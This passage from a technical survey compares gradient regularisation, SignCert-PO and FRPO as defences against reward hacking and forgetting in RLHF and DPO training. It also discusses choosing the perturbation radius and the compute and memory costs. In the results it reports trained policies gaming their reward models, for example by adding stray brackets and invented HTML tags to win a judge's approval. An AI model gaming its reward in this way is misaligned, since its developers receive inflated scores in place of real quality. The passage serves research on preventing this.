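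Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured this with a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled the preference pairs used to train a smaller proxy model, then evaluated the policy trained against that proxy. With Pythia-1B on TL;DR, GRPO's win rate against human-written summaries peaked at 55.8% and ended at 21.0%, even though the proxy's scores kept rising. One of the final summaries was a string of fragments separated by slashes.

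The usual defence is RLHF's KL penalty, which restrains every change, whether or not the reward model is accurate there.

### Penalising the length of the gradient

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the KL penalty with one on the length of the policy gradient:

$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta) - \gamma\,\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2$$

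They note that likelihood displacement doesn't occur when GRPO trains on the policy's own responses, so the squeezing argument for SAM doesn't apply. They seek flatness instead because reward hacking often exploits narrow peaks in the reward.

In the second-order expansion of SAM's loss, the leading penalty is $\rho\|\nabla L\|$. Gradient regularisation penalises the squared length instead, so it weakens as the gradient shrinks. The derivative of half the squared length is the Hessian times the gradient, which two gradients are enough to approximate:

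```
given: policy weights θ, step α, strength γ, Adam

for each batch of prompts:
    sample 8 responses per prompt, score them, compute advantages
    g1 = gradient of the loss −J at θ, clipped to length 10
    move the weights to θ + α·g1
    g2 = gradient there, same responses and advantages, clipped to 10
    restore θ
    Adam step with g1 + (γ/α)·(g2 − g1), clipped to length 1
```

If $\gamma = \alpha$, the last line uses only $g_2$, which is SAM's update without the normalisation. Ackermann and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.001 throughout and $\gamma$ to the same value in their mathematics experiments, so those runs used SAM with a perturbation of length at most 0.01. For instruction-following with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they set $\gamma$ to 0.03, which gives $30g_2 - 29g_1$, a much stronger correction than SAM's.

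They perturb only the transformer blocks, not the embeddings or output layer, because this made training more stable. Logits-SAM instead perturbs the output layer and leaves the transformer blocks unchanged.

### From a flat reward to an accurate one

The theoretical argument starts from a result in Hyun Kyu Lee and Sung Whan Yoon's *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies continuous control, where an action is a list of numbers. Suppose a policy draws its actions from a bell curve whose centre depends on the policy's weights. Changing the weights moves the centre, so if small changes to the weights don't affect the expected reward, small shifts in the actions don't either. Lee and Yoon assumed that the reward is constant around the optimum, while Ackermann and colleagues allow it to fall slightly.

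Two further steps connect this to reward hacking. If the reward model's scores vary smoothly, a flat maximum makes it unlikely that two similar actions get very different scores. And if the true reward changes only slowly between similar actions, any pair with very different scores must contain a scoring error. Suppose that the true rewards of two similar actions differ by at most $d$, and that with probability $P$ the reward model's scores for such a pair differ by more than $K$, where $K > d$. Its Bradley–Terry loss then exceeds that of the true reward by at least

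$$2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(d)\big)^2 P$$

With $K = 2$, $d = 0.5$ and $P = 0.1$, the excess is at least 0.013.

This is a lower bound on the error, so removing sharp pairs removes only one source of error. A reward model can also be wrong across a broad, flat region. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their penalty could cause reward hacking in that case, although they haven't seen this happen. The proof is for continuous actions, but there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two pieces of text.

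The algorithm also departs from the objective in its second pass. A perturbed policy would write different responses, but sampling them would be slow, so Ackermann and colleagues reuse the first set. They found it unnecessary to correct for the change in the responses' probabilities. A short calculation shows what this leaves out. With $s = \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the curvature of the expected reward is

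$$\nabla^2 J = \mathbb{E}\big[A\,s s^{\top}\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[A\,\nabla^2\log\pi_\theta\big]$$

The first term comes from the change in how often the policy generates each response, and reuse without correction omits it. For one-token responses with fixed features, the second term is zero because the advantages sum to zero, which removes the softmax's normalising term. Curvature cancels in DPO for the same reason. The two passes would then give the same gradient, and the penalty would have no effect. In a full network the second term isn't zero, but the algorithm penalises only part of the curvature that the theory covers.

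### Results with gradient regularisation

Some evidence connects small gradients with accurate rewards. In a TL;DR run with Qwen2.5-0.5B and strong regularisation, the reward model's loss on the policy's own responses fell below its starting value. Ackermann and colleagues didn't see this drop with a KL penalty or with reference resets, which periodically replace the reference model with the current policy.

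Ackermann and colleagues first tested the idea with reference resets, because the gradient shrinks late in each interval between resets. With GRPO, resets raised Pythia-1B's win rate on TL;DR from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed KL penalty did as well. With DPO, resets changed the win rate by less than two points on all four models tested. They suggest this is because DPO has no reward model with sharp peaks to exploit. If so, this benefit of flatness is specific to training with a reward model.

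The main experiments used Qwen2.5 models on two tasks. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, GPT-4.1-nano both labelled the preference pairs and judged the final responses against reference answers. On GSM8K, the reward came from a 1.5-billion-weight language model that saw the correct answer and rated each solution. The figures are win rates for AlpacaFarm and test accuracy for GSM8K, in per cent:

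| Training | AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, 3B | GSM8K, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

Without a penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost almost all its ability to solve GSM8K problems. In the runs with the smaller model, the policy learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. Gradient regularisation prevented the collapse. Since $\gamma$ equalled $\alpha$ here, this is also good evidence for the unnormalised SAM update.

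Gradient regularisation's lead over the KL penalty on GSM8K is less certain. Ackermann and colleagues tuned the strength of both penalties on AlpacaFarm but not on GSM8K, where the regularised runs also used a higher learning rate. When they repeated the whole pipeline for the 1.5-billion-weight model with three different reward models, gradient regularisation helped most with the weaker ones, while reference resets did slightly better with the strongest.

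Lee and Yoon have since applied SAM itself to GRPO in *Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026). They train on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers, so they use neither human preferences nor a learned reward model. They want to preserve variety in the model's solutions, because GRPO tends to concentrate on the most likely correct solutions and lose rarer ones. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was trained with occasional SAM steps, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 64.8% to 67.3%, and accuracy on a single attempt fell from 15.6% to 15.2%. Both differences are within the reported uncertainty.

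Kim, Lee and Yoon attribute the benefit of flatness in GRPO to $\mathbb{E}[A\,ss^{\top}]$ and treat the other curvature term as negligible. Ackermann and colleagues' method keeps only that other term and still works, so it remains unclear why flatness helps GRPO. Kim, Lee and Yoon also describe their work as the first use of SAM in language model post-training, but logits-SAM, ShaPO and the unlearning methods came earlier.

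### Reward errors that reverse an update

Ono and colleagues perturb the reward model instead of the policy. The sign of a response's advantage determines whether training makes the response more or less likely, so an error that flips the sign makes training reinforce a bad response or suppress a good one. Their method, SignCert-PO, finds the smallest change to the reward model's weights that would flip each sign.

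Doing this for all the weights would require a separate gradient for every response. Ono and colleagues therefore perturb only the last layer, which turns a vector of features $h_j$ into a score $w^{\top}h_j + b$. With $\bar h$ for the group's average features, a change $\delta$ to $w$ gives

$$A_j(w+\delta) = A_j(w) + \delta^{\top}(h_j - \bar h)$$

The most damaging $\delta$ lies along $h_j - \bar h$, so the smallest change that can flip the sign has length

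$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar h\|}$$

The score is linear in $w$, so the worst-case perturbation here has an exact formula, whereas SAM's is only approximate. An advantage's sign flips easily if the advantage is small or the response's features are unusual for its group. The true flip distance can be shorter than $\Delta_j$, because errors in the earlier layers can also flip the sign. Still, when Ono and colleagues randomly perturbed the whole reward model, responses with a larger $\Delta_j$ kept their signs more often, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

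SignCert-PO then replaces each advantage with its worst value when the last layer can move by up to $\kappa$:

$$\tilde A_j = \left(1 - \frac{\kappa}{\Delta_j}\right)A_j$$

For the four responses from earlier, with assumed feature distances and $\kappa = 0.1$, this gives:

| Advantage | Feature distance | Flip distance | Multiplier | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
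| 0.2 | 4 | 0.05 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| −0.2 | 4 | 0.05 | −1.0 | 0.2 |
| −2.0 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.8 | −1.6 |

The first and last responses have equally large advantages, but the first loses more of its advantage because its features are unusual. The advantages of the middle two change sign. Ono and colleagues mostly describe their method as down-weighting, but it can also reverse the sign of an advantage. They set $\kappa$ so that a chosen fraction of each batch has a flip distance shorter than $\kappa$, and the best fraction for Pythia-1B was 0.4. In that run, training pushed 40% of the responses in the opposite direction from plain GRPO.

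The method needs no second pass, because the scores and features are already available. The table compares it with GRPO and with the best of three earlier defences against reward hacking. The figures are win rates against reference responses, in per cent, with a gold model or GPT-4.1-nano as the judge:

| Task and policy | Before | GRPO | Best earlier defence | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
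| TL;DR, Pythia-1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 78.3 | 66.0 |
| TL;DR, Pythia-2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5-3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5-3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO helps most where GRPO collapses. On TL;DR with Qwen2.5-1.5B, it did no better than GRPO at any setting, and on the 3-billion-parameter model the gain was within the variation between runs. Ono and colleagues chose each method's settings by its win rate on the evaluation prompts, so all these figures are somewhat optimistic.

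Even on Pythia-1B, SignCert-PO's 39-point gain over GRPO depends on when training stops. If each run is stopped at its best point, SignCert-PO's win rate is 62.1%, about 6 points higher than GRPO's. But finding that point requires a trustworthy judge, which developers often don't have.

Most of the gain also doesn't depend on the feature distances. Ono and colleagues tried a version that uses only the size of each advantage, in effect subtracting the same amount from all of them. It reached 54.3%, achieving 85% of the full method's improvement over GRPO. Adding the distances raised the score by another 5.7 points.

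SignCert-PO does not replace other safeguards, since quality still collapsed when the KL penalty was very weak. It can also make results worse. When the proxy reward model had been trained on 2.3 million pairs and overfitted, GRPO reached 64.1% on Pythia-1B, while SignCert-PO reached at most 56.1% across six settings. These results come from single runs.

### A neighbourhood of policies

*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* addresses damage that happens after RLHF, when someone fine-tunes the model on another task. Its method, fine-tuning robust policy optimisation (FRPO), maximises the lowest expected reward among all policies $Q$ near the current one:

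$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{Q:\;\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\pi_\theta)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\rho$ limits a KL divergence averaged over prompts, so it restricts how much the model's output distribution can change. SAM's radius instead limits the size of the weight change, but some large weight changes barely affect the output and some small ones affect it a great deal.

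The inner minimum has a closed form. The worst nearby policy multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{-r/\lambda}$, where a smaller $\lambda$ corresponds to a larger neighbourhood. With $\lambda$ as a fixed setting, the reward part of the objective becomes

$$-\lambda\,\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\big]$$

Suppose one policy always earns a reward of 0.8, while another earns 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. Under GRPO, the second scores higher because its average reward is 0.9. With $\lambda = 2$, it still scores higher, at 0.87. With $\lambda = 0.2$, it scores only 0.45, because the worst nearby policy gives the zero-reward response 94% of the time.

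This is the same exponential weighting that KLDPO uses, applied to the policy's own responses instead of preference pairs. FRPO therefore doesn't need to perturb the model's weights or compute a second gradient. But it can find the worst case only among the responses it samples. If a harmful response has a 1% chance of appearing, about 92% of groups of eight won't contain it, and those groups provide no information about it.

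For a small neighbourhood, the best $\lambda$ is about the standard deviation of the reward divided by $\sqrt{2\rho}$. In the FRPO experiments, ordinary fine-tuning produced a divergence of 0.02 to 0.3 per token. Using those values for $\rho$ and a standard deviation of 0.07 gives a $\lambda$ between 0.09 and 0.35, which includes the best value found by trial, 0.2. However, the $\rho$ in the objective covers a whole response, not a single token. By the same formula, a $\lambda$ of 0.2 corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 0.06, while a divergence of 0.02 per token adds up to 2 over 100 tokens. Real fine-tuning therefore soon leaves the neighbourhood, as it does with SAM in unlearning.

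The clearest figures come from mathematics, where answers were again checked automatically. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about 73% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, after training with either GRPO or FRPO. Fine-tuning on code then reduced the GRPO model's score to 42.3% and that of the FRPO model with $\lambda = 2$ to 64.5%. Both learned to code about equally well, scoring 62.5% and 62.4% on a programming test. The benefit of FRPO did not rise steadily with $\lambda$, as the MATH500 score was 59.3% at 0.2, 53.6% at 0.5 and 63.1% at 1.

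In the safety experiments, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B learned to refuse harmful requests and were then fine-tuned on general instructions or on GSM8K. The FRPO models kept higher refusal rates than the GRPO models after both kinds of fine-tuning. The Mistral models scored 56.2% on GSM8K with FRPO and 55.5% with GRPO, so weaker learning of the new task doesn't explain the difference in refusals.

In one of these tests, a model trained with GRPO and SAM kept more of its safety reward after fine-tuning on GSM8K than one trained with GRPO alone, but less than the FRPO model. This is fair evidence that SAM helps against forgetting. It doesn't show which neighbourhood is better, because the SAM run used a default radius of 0.05, while FRPO's $\lambda$ came from a sweep.

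### Different worst cases for different failures

| Method | Worst case over | Limit on the change | Intended protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient regularisation | policy weights | a short step along the gradient | against exploiting narrow peaks in the reward |
| SignCert-PO | last layer of the reward model | weight distance, separately for each response | against updates in the wrong direction |
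| FRPO | the policy's output distribution | KL divergence | against forgetting in later fine-tuning |

For the four responses from earlier, gradient regularisation keeps the advantages of 2.0, 0.2, −0.2 and −2.0 but changes the gradients they multiply. SignCert-PO changes the advantages to 1.2, −0.2, 0.2 and −1.6. Ignoring clipping and a correction for small groups, FRPO with $\lambda = 2$ acts as if they were 1.42, 0.58, 0.27 and −2.27. It pushes hardest against the worst response and raises the probability of the third, even though the third scored below average.

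Suppose the first response gets its high score from a stray HTML tag. SignCert-PO still reinforces it, at 60% of the original strength, because it reverses an update only when the error is large relative to the advantage. Gradient regularisation helps only if the extra reward disappears when the policy changes slightly. FRPO treats the score as correct. It still reduces the upward push, but only as a side effect of capping effective advantages at $\lambda$. If the reward model mistakenly gives a good response a very low score, FRPO pushes that response down harder than GRPO would.

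For brittle refusals, by contrast, gradient regularisation seems more promising than SignCert-PO, whose perturbation is unrelated to later changes to the policy. Gradient regularisation might help, as SAM did, but Ackermann and colleagues didn't test their models after further fine-tuning.

No published experiment compares the three methods directly, although three researchers worked on both gradient regularisation and SignCert-PO. The AlpacaFarm results for those two methods aren't comparable, because the starting Qwen2.5-1.5B model had a win rate of 20.6% in one set-up and 37.8% in the other. The two methods could be combined, since SignCert-PO changes the advantages before either gradient pass begins.

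## Choosing the radius

No published radius is a safe default for preference training, because the same value can produce a negligible perturbation in one set-up and a destructive one in another. In the studies described so far, radii ranged from $10^{-5}$ for logits-SAM to 0.05 for SAM with GRPO.

### What a fixed length means

Suppose a radius of 0.05 works well when SAM perturbs every weight in Pythia-2.8B, and a developer wants to perturb only the output matrix, which holds 4.64% of the weights. Keeping the typical change per weight the same would require a smaller radius of $0.05 \times \sqrt{0.0464}$, or about 0.011. But keeping the rise in the loss the same would require a larger radius, because that rise is, to first order, the radius times the length of the gradient for the perturbed weights, and the output matrix has only part of the gradient. If it had a quarter of the squared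 gradient, its gradient would be half as long, and the radius would have to double to 0.1.

The rise in the loss is the better guide to choosing the radius, because it measures how strongly the perturbation affects training. By that measure, ShaPO needs about the same radius as a method that perturbs all the neurons, since the 1% of neurons it selects account for roughly 90% of the rise. Yang and colleagues don't report $\rho$, so anyone reproducing ShaPO should look for the value in the released code and record it with the results.

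Yang and colleagues also varied the share of neurons that ShaPO perturbs. The out-of-distribution attack success rate on Llama-3-8B fell as the share grew from 0.01% to 1%, then gradually rose. If the radius stayed the same, perturbing more neurons also made the perturbation stronger, so part of the improvement up to 1% may come from strength alone. Added strength is unlikely to explain the later rise, because going from 1% to all the neurons would make the perturbation only about 11% stronger.

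Rescaling the weights changes the effect of a given $\rho$ even when the model's behaviour stays the same. For example, suppose a model's output is the product of two weights, $u$ and $v$. With $u = v = 1$, a perturbation of length 0.1 in the direction that raises the output fastest moves it from 1 to about 1.15. With $u = 10$ and $v = 0.1$, the output is still 1, but a perturbation of the same length moves it to about 2. Logits-SAM has the same problem, because multiplying the hidden states by 10 and dividing the output matrix by 10 leaves the logits unchanged but makes a perturbation of fixed length change them ten times as much.

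### Adaptive SAM

Kwon, Kim and colleagues proposed adaptive SAM (ASAM) in 2021 to remove this dependence on scale. ASAM limits each weight's change relative to the weight's own size. In its simplest form, with all operations on individual weights, the limit and the resulting perturbation are

$$\left\|\frac{\epsilon}{|\theta|}\right\|_2 \le \rho, \qquad \epsilon = \rho\,\frac{\theta^2\,\nabla L}{\big\|\,|\theta|\,\nabla L\,\big\|_2}$$

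Under ASAM, large weights can move further than small ones. In the two-weight example, a radius of 0.1 raises each weight by about 7%, so the output goes from 1 to 1.15 in both versions of the model.

An ASAM radius has different units from a SAM radius. If every weight had a size of 0.02, ASAM with $\rho = 2.5$ would give the same perturbation as SAM with $\rho = 0.05$. Switching between them without changing $\rho$ would then make the perturbation about 50 times weaker or stronger.

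This formula never perturbs weights that are exactly zero, which causes a problem with LoRA. One of LoRA's two added matrices starts at zero, so the other initially has zero gradient, and the first perturbation is zero divided by zero. Adding a small constant to $|\theta|$ avoids this.

ASAM corrects only for the scale of the weights. The best radius can still depend on the loss, response length and the choice of weights. Logits-SAM and ShaPO both use the Euclidean norm, so their results don't show whether ASAM would make a radius easier to reuse in DPO.

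### The logits-SAM sweep

Luo and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO at four radii and without SAM. The figures are win rates in per cent:

| ρ | HH, against starting model | HH, against preferred responses | TL;DR, against starting model | TL;DR, against preferred responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.52 | 56.35 | 84.21 | 34.78 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 69.47 | 58.27 | 87.79 | 33.97 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 72.28 | 60.51 | 89.58 | 36.57 |
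| $10^{-3}$ | 68.49 | 59.52 | 84.25 | 29.93 |
| $10^{-2}$ | 65.49 | 56.31 | 81.56 | 29.31 |

Only a radius of $10^{-4}$ beats ordinary DPO in all four columns. At $10^{-3}$ the results are mixed, with a gain of 3.2 points against the preferred responses on HH and a loss of 4.9 points on TL;DR. At $10^{-2}$ every win rate is below that of ordinary DPO, though by only 0.04 points in one column. The useful range seems narrow, but the tested radii are a factor of ten apart and the table has no measure of variation between runs. The best radius could be anywhere from just above $10^{-5}$ to just below $10^{-3}$.

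For their main results, Luo and colleagues chose from $10^{-5}$, $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$:

| Base loss | Pythia-2.8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-5}$ |
| SLiC-HF | $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-4}$ |
| CPO | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-5}$ |

For every loss, the radius chosen for Mistral-7B was ten times smaller than the one for Pythia-2.8B. The two models also had different training data, so model size may not be the reason. On both models, the radius chosen for SLiC-HF was ten times larger than for the other losses. Its hinge loss gives the same weight to every pair that hasn't reached the target gap, so a perturbation changes the weights of fewer pairs, which may be why a larger radius works. Three of the six chosen values are at the edge of the range tested, so a value outside it might have worked better.

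Luo and colleagues quote a recommended range of 0.01 to 0.5 for full SAM, which is far above these radii. They attribute the difference to logits-SAM perturbing only the output layer. That can't be the whole explanation, because for a given radius, perturbing part of a model never raises the loss more, to first order, than perturbing all of it.

Another explanation is the length of the responses. An image classifier makes one prediction per example, while a DPO pair can contain hundreds of tokens whose log-probabilities add up. For two 200-token responses and a radius of $10^{-4}$, we estimated earlier that the margin could fall by at most 0.03 to 0.57, depending on how closely the tokens' gradients align. At $10^{-2}$, the first-order estimates rise to 2.8 and 57. Even a fall of 2.8 would reverse the order of a pair with a margin of 2, which would explain why training suffered.

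If this explanation is correct, 0.05 could also be too large for full SAM on DPO, whose gradient is at least as long. But Fan and colleagues used 0.01 with some success in unlearning on a 7-billion-weight model, so the estimate doesn't apply to every loss and model. Rounding to bfloat16 can also weaken the perturbation and so hide the difference.

### A collapse in agent training

SAM can fail when the radius is too large. In *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (September 2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct agents that would keep working after compression or added noise. They trained the agents on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and included SAM as a baseline. With $\rho = 0.1$, SAM's performance collapsed. They then reduced $\rho$ to 0.005,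 and SAM trained normally.

Their SAM baseline perturbed a multiplier on each channel of the feed-forward blocks, initially set to 1, rather than the weights directly. The model has about 250,000 such channels, so a perturbation of length 0.1 changes a typical multiplier by only 0.02%. Another baseline added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every multiplier. That perturbation is about 500 times as long, yet the agent completed 50.6% of WebShop tasks, compared with 57.0% after ordinary training. A short step in the worst direction can do more damage than a much longer random one, so the SAM radius can't be chosen from the level of random noise a model tolerates.

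Changing a channel's multiplier has the same effect as scaling one column of the next weight matrix. Each column has 1,536 weights. If their typical size is 0.02, the column's length is about 0.8, so the radius of 0.1 corresponds to a weight perturbation of about 0.08, which is within the range usually recommended for full SAM.

At 0.005, the baseline trained without collapsing but brought no consistent benefit. It completed 52.3% of WebShop tasks and 86.9% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 57.0% and 87.6% for ordinary training. On ALFWorld, it did better than ordinary training after 4-bit compression (59.6% against 47.8%) but much worse after a fifth of the channels were pruned (22.0% against 41.7%). Wang and colleagues report no SAM runs between 0.005 and 0.1, so an intermediate radius might have worked better. They also used a reinforcement learning objective rather than a loss on preference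 pairs, so the collapse doesn't establish an upper limit on the radius for DPO.

### How splitting the batch changes the perturbation

Splitting a batch across processors or gradient accumulation steps can also change how strong an effect a given radius has, because each separate perturbation has the full length $\rho$, however few preference pairs it is computed from.

Luo, Harandi and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, analyse what happens when each perturbation comes from a micro-batch of $m$ examples. For small radii and learning rates, SAM then acts approximately like ordinary training with an added penalty of $\rho\,\mathbb{E}\|g_m\|$, where $g_m$ is the average gradient of one micro-batch. This length depends on $m$, because differences between examples cancel less in a small group. Luo and colleagues prove that

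$$\|\nabla L\| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\|g_m\| \;\le\; \sqrt{\|\nabla L\|^2 + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(V)}{m}}$$

where $V$ is the covariance of the gradients from single examples and $\operatorname{tr}(V)$ is their total variance.

Suppose the full gradient has length 1 and the total variance is 64. The upper limit is 1.4 for 64 pairs, 1.7 for 32 and 4.1 for four. If the real lengths are close to these limits, moving a run from two processors with 32 pairs each to 16 processors with four each makes the penalty about 2.4 times as strong. When differences between pairs dominate the gradient, multiplying $\rho$ by the square root of the ratio of the new $m$ to the old roughly compensates, which here means dividing $\rho$ by 2.8. The theory covers plain gradient descent, so with AdamW this is only a starting point for a new search.

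On images, SAM has often worked better when each perturbation is computed from fewer examples. In *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022), SAM's improvement grew steadily as the micro-batches shrank, with the batch size fixed at 256. Luo and colleagues note that a perturbation computed from the whole training set gives little or no improvement. *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization* (2021) reports the best results when each processor computed the perturbation from its own gradients. Computing the perturbation on a different batch from the one used for the update eliminated SAM's benefit, while using 20% of the same batch worked as well as using all of it.

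It's unclear whether small groups help DPO as much. Luo and colleagues argue that small groups flatten the loss because $V$ is close to the Hessian for a log-likelihood loss near a minimum. In DPO, this approximation fails for pairs the model has learned with high confidence. At a margin of 4, a pair contributes only 1/55 as much to the average squared gradient as to the logistic part of the Hessian. The variance penalty would therefore act mainly on badly ordered pairs, including mislabelled ones.

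In the published DPO set-ups, each perturbation may have been computed from fewer pairs than the full batch. ShaPO's algorithm normalises the gradient of the whole batch, but Yang and colleagues trained on two GPUs with two accumulation steps. For their smaller models, code that perturbed each piece separately would use 32 pairs at a time instead of 128. For logits-SAM, Luo and colleagues used two GPUs with a batch of 64 for Pythia-2.8B and four GPUs with a batch of 128 for Mistral-7B. If each GPU computed its own perturbation, it used at most 32 pairs in both cases.

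Copying settings between papers can also cause errors because $m$ has two definitions. In the papers above, it is the number of examples in a micro-batch, but in *mSAM* (2023) it is the number of micro-batches. For a batch of 64 pairs, $m = 4$ means sixteen perturbations under the first definition and four under the second.

### A search procedure

For logits-SAM, Luo and colleagues recommend starting at $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-4}$ and searching more finely nearby if resources permit. For other set-ups, a short measurement can replace a guess:

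1. Fix the perturbed weights, $\beta$, the number format and the number of pairs behind each perturbation, since changing any of them changes what $\rho$ means.
2. Run both passes on a few hundred pairs at one small radius, without updating the model, and record the average fall in the margin. The fall is roughly proportional to $\rho$ while the perturbation is small, so this one measurement gives an estimate for other radii.
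3. Start at the radius that would lower the margin by about 0.1. This is a rule of thumb, chosen because it lies within the range estimated above for the best logits-SAM radius.
4. Train with that radius, with one ten times smaller, with one ten times larger, and with $\rho = 0$. If the best result is at either end, extend the range. Then try values about three times smaller and larger than the best one.
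5. Choose the radius on held-out pairs and prompts that play no part in the final evaluation, and repeat the chosen run and the $\rho = 0$ run with several random seeds.

The following measurements help to tell whether a radius is too small or too large:

| Measurement | Radius too small | Radius too large |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in loss between passes | hidden by numerical noise | far from the estimate $\rho\|g_1\|$ |
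| Order of pairs in the second pass | almost unchanged | many correctly ordered pairs reverse |
| Angle between the two gradients | close to zero | near or above 90 degrees |
| Loss at the unperturbed weights | follows the $\rho = 0$ run | falls much more slowly, or rises |
| Held-out results | match $\rho = 0$ within seed variation | worse than $\rho = 0$ |

No single row is conclusive. A small angle, for example, can accompany a useful change in the relative weights of the pairs.

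Robustness and ordinary performance can also respond differently to the radius, so a developer who measures only robustness can miss most of the damage from a radius that is too large. Wang and colleagues found this with their own method, which adds random noise to the channel multipliers during training. At a noise scale of 0.1, the agent completed 17.7% of WebShop tasks under heavy test noise, no better than the 18.7% without training noise. A scale of 0.2 raised this to 30.1%. At 0.3 it was still 25.9%, but success without test noise had fallen from 60.0% to 48.3%.

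A suitable radius can become unsuitable during training because the perturbation's length stays fixed while the margins' sensitivity to the weights changes. One can detect this by logging throughout training how much the perturbation lowers the margin.

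## Time and memory costs

Full SAM adds a second forward and backward pass to each training step. A developer can estimate the extra time by counting passes and the extra memory by counting perturbed weights. Published measurements mostly agree with these estimates, but ShaPO on larger models takes much longer than expected from its schedule.

### Counting passes

A backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, because it computes one set of gradients for the activations (the values passed between layers) and another for the weights. If a forward pass takes 1 unit of arithmetic, ordinary DPO uses about 3 units on the trained model, for a forward and a backward pass, and 1 on the reference model, which needs only a forward pass.

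The DPO loss uses only log-probabilities from the reference model, as in the code from RLHF Book's *Lecture 6*, so storing them in advance lowers the compute per step to 3. This saves no time in a single one-epoch run, because computing them beforehand takes the same forward pass. It does save time over further epochs or further runs on the same data, as in a search for the radius.

SAM adds 3 to each step it perturbs, and its second pass can reuse the reference values:

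| Method | Reference model run live | Reference outputs stored |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4 | 3 |
| Full SAM | 7 (+75%) | 6 (+100%) |
| Full SAM every fifth step | 4.6 (+15%) | 3.6 (+20%) |

The percentages are higher with stored outputs only because ordinary DPO uses less compute in that case. Code that runs the reference model again in the second pass uses 8 units of compute per step, with no benefit from the repeated run.

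*Sparse Layer Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports times consistent with this count. When fine-tuning a small image model without a reference model, an epoch took 119 seconds with AdamW and 231 seconds with full SAM, nearly twice as long.

Perturbing only every fifth step reduces the extra computation, as does perturbing at every step but using only a fifth of the pairs in each batch to find the perturbation. Either method adds 0.6 per step on average. Bahri and colleagues used a quarter of each batch, and their slowdown of about 25% matches the count for training without a reference model. Using fewer pairs requires retuning the radius.

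### Memory for the perturbation

To restore the weights after the second pass, the code must keep either the perturbation or a copy of the original weights. That means one extra number for every perturbed weight:

| Weights perturbed | 16-bit numbers | 32-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 billion | 5.6 GB | 11.2 GB |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 32 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 280 GB |

The 32-bit column is the safer guide, since rounding to 16 bits can erase most of a small perturbation.

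Luo and colleagues found that full SAM ran out of memory on Pythia-2.8B even with a batch size of 1. They used data-parallel training on two A100 GPUs, so each GPU held the whole model, and they reported that SAM's extra buffer took more than 10 GB. By a rough calculation, the weights, gradients and AdamW's two running averages take 45 GB in 32-bit format, and the reference model takes another 11 GB. The perturbation raises the total to 67 GB before any activations. If the code also kept a copy of the original weights, the total would be 78 GB, close to the 80 GB available on the largest A100.

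Storing the reference model's outputs saves GPU memory even when it saves no time, because the model no longer has to stay on the GPU. This frees as much memory as the perturbation needs if both use the same number format. Full SAM with stored outputs therefore needs about the same peak memory as ordinary DPO that keeps the reference model on the GPU.

Many training set-ups already keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights beside a 16-bit working copy. They can perturb the working copy and restore it from the master copy without an extra buffer, but the perturbation is then fully subject to 16-bit rounding.

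For larger models, developers usually split the training state among GPUs. Luo and colleagues did this for Mistral-7B with DeepSpeed ZeRO-3, which splits the weights, gradients and optimiser averages. The perturbation can be split the same way, so the 280 GB perturbation for a 70-billion-weight model takes up 8.75 GB on each of 32 GPUs. But the GPUs then share a single set of weights, and using a different full-model perturbation on each GPU would require each to hold all 280 GB. Developers who split the training state therefore normally use one perturbation for the whole batch.

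Perturbing less often saves time but not peak memory, because the perturbed steps still need the full buffer.

### The cost of logits-SAM

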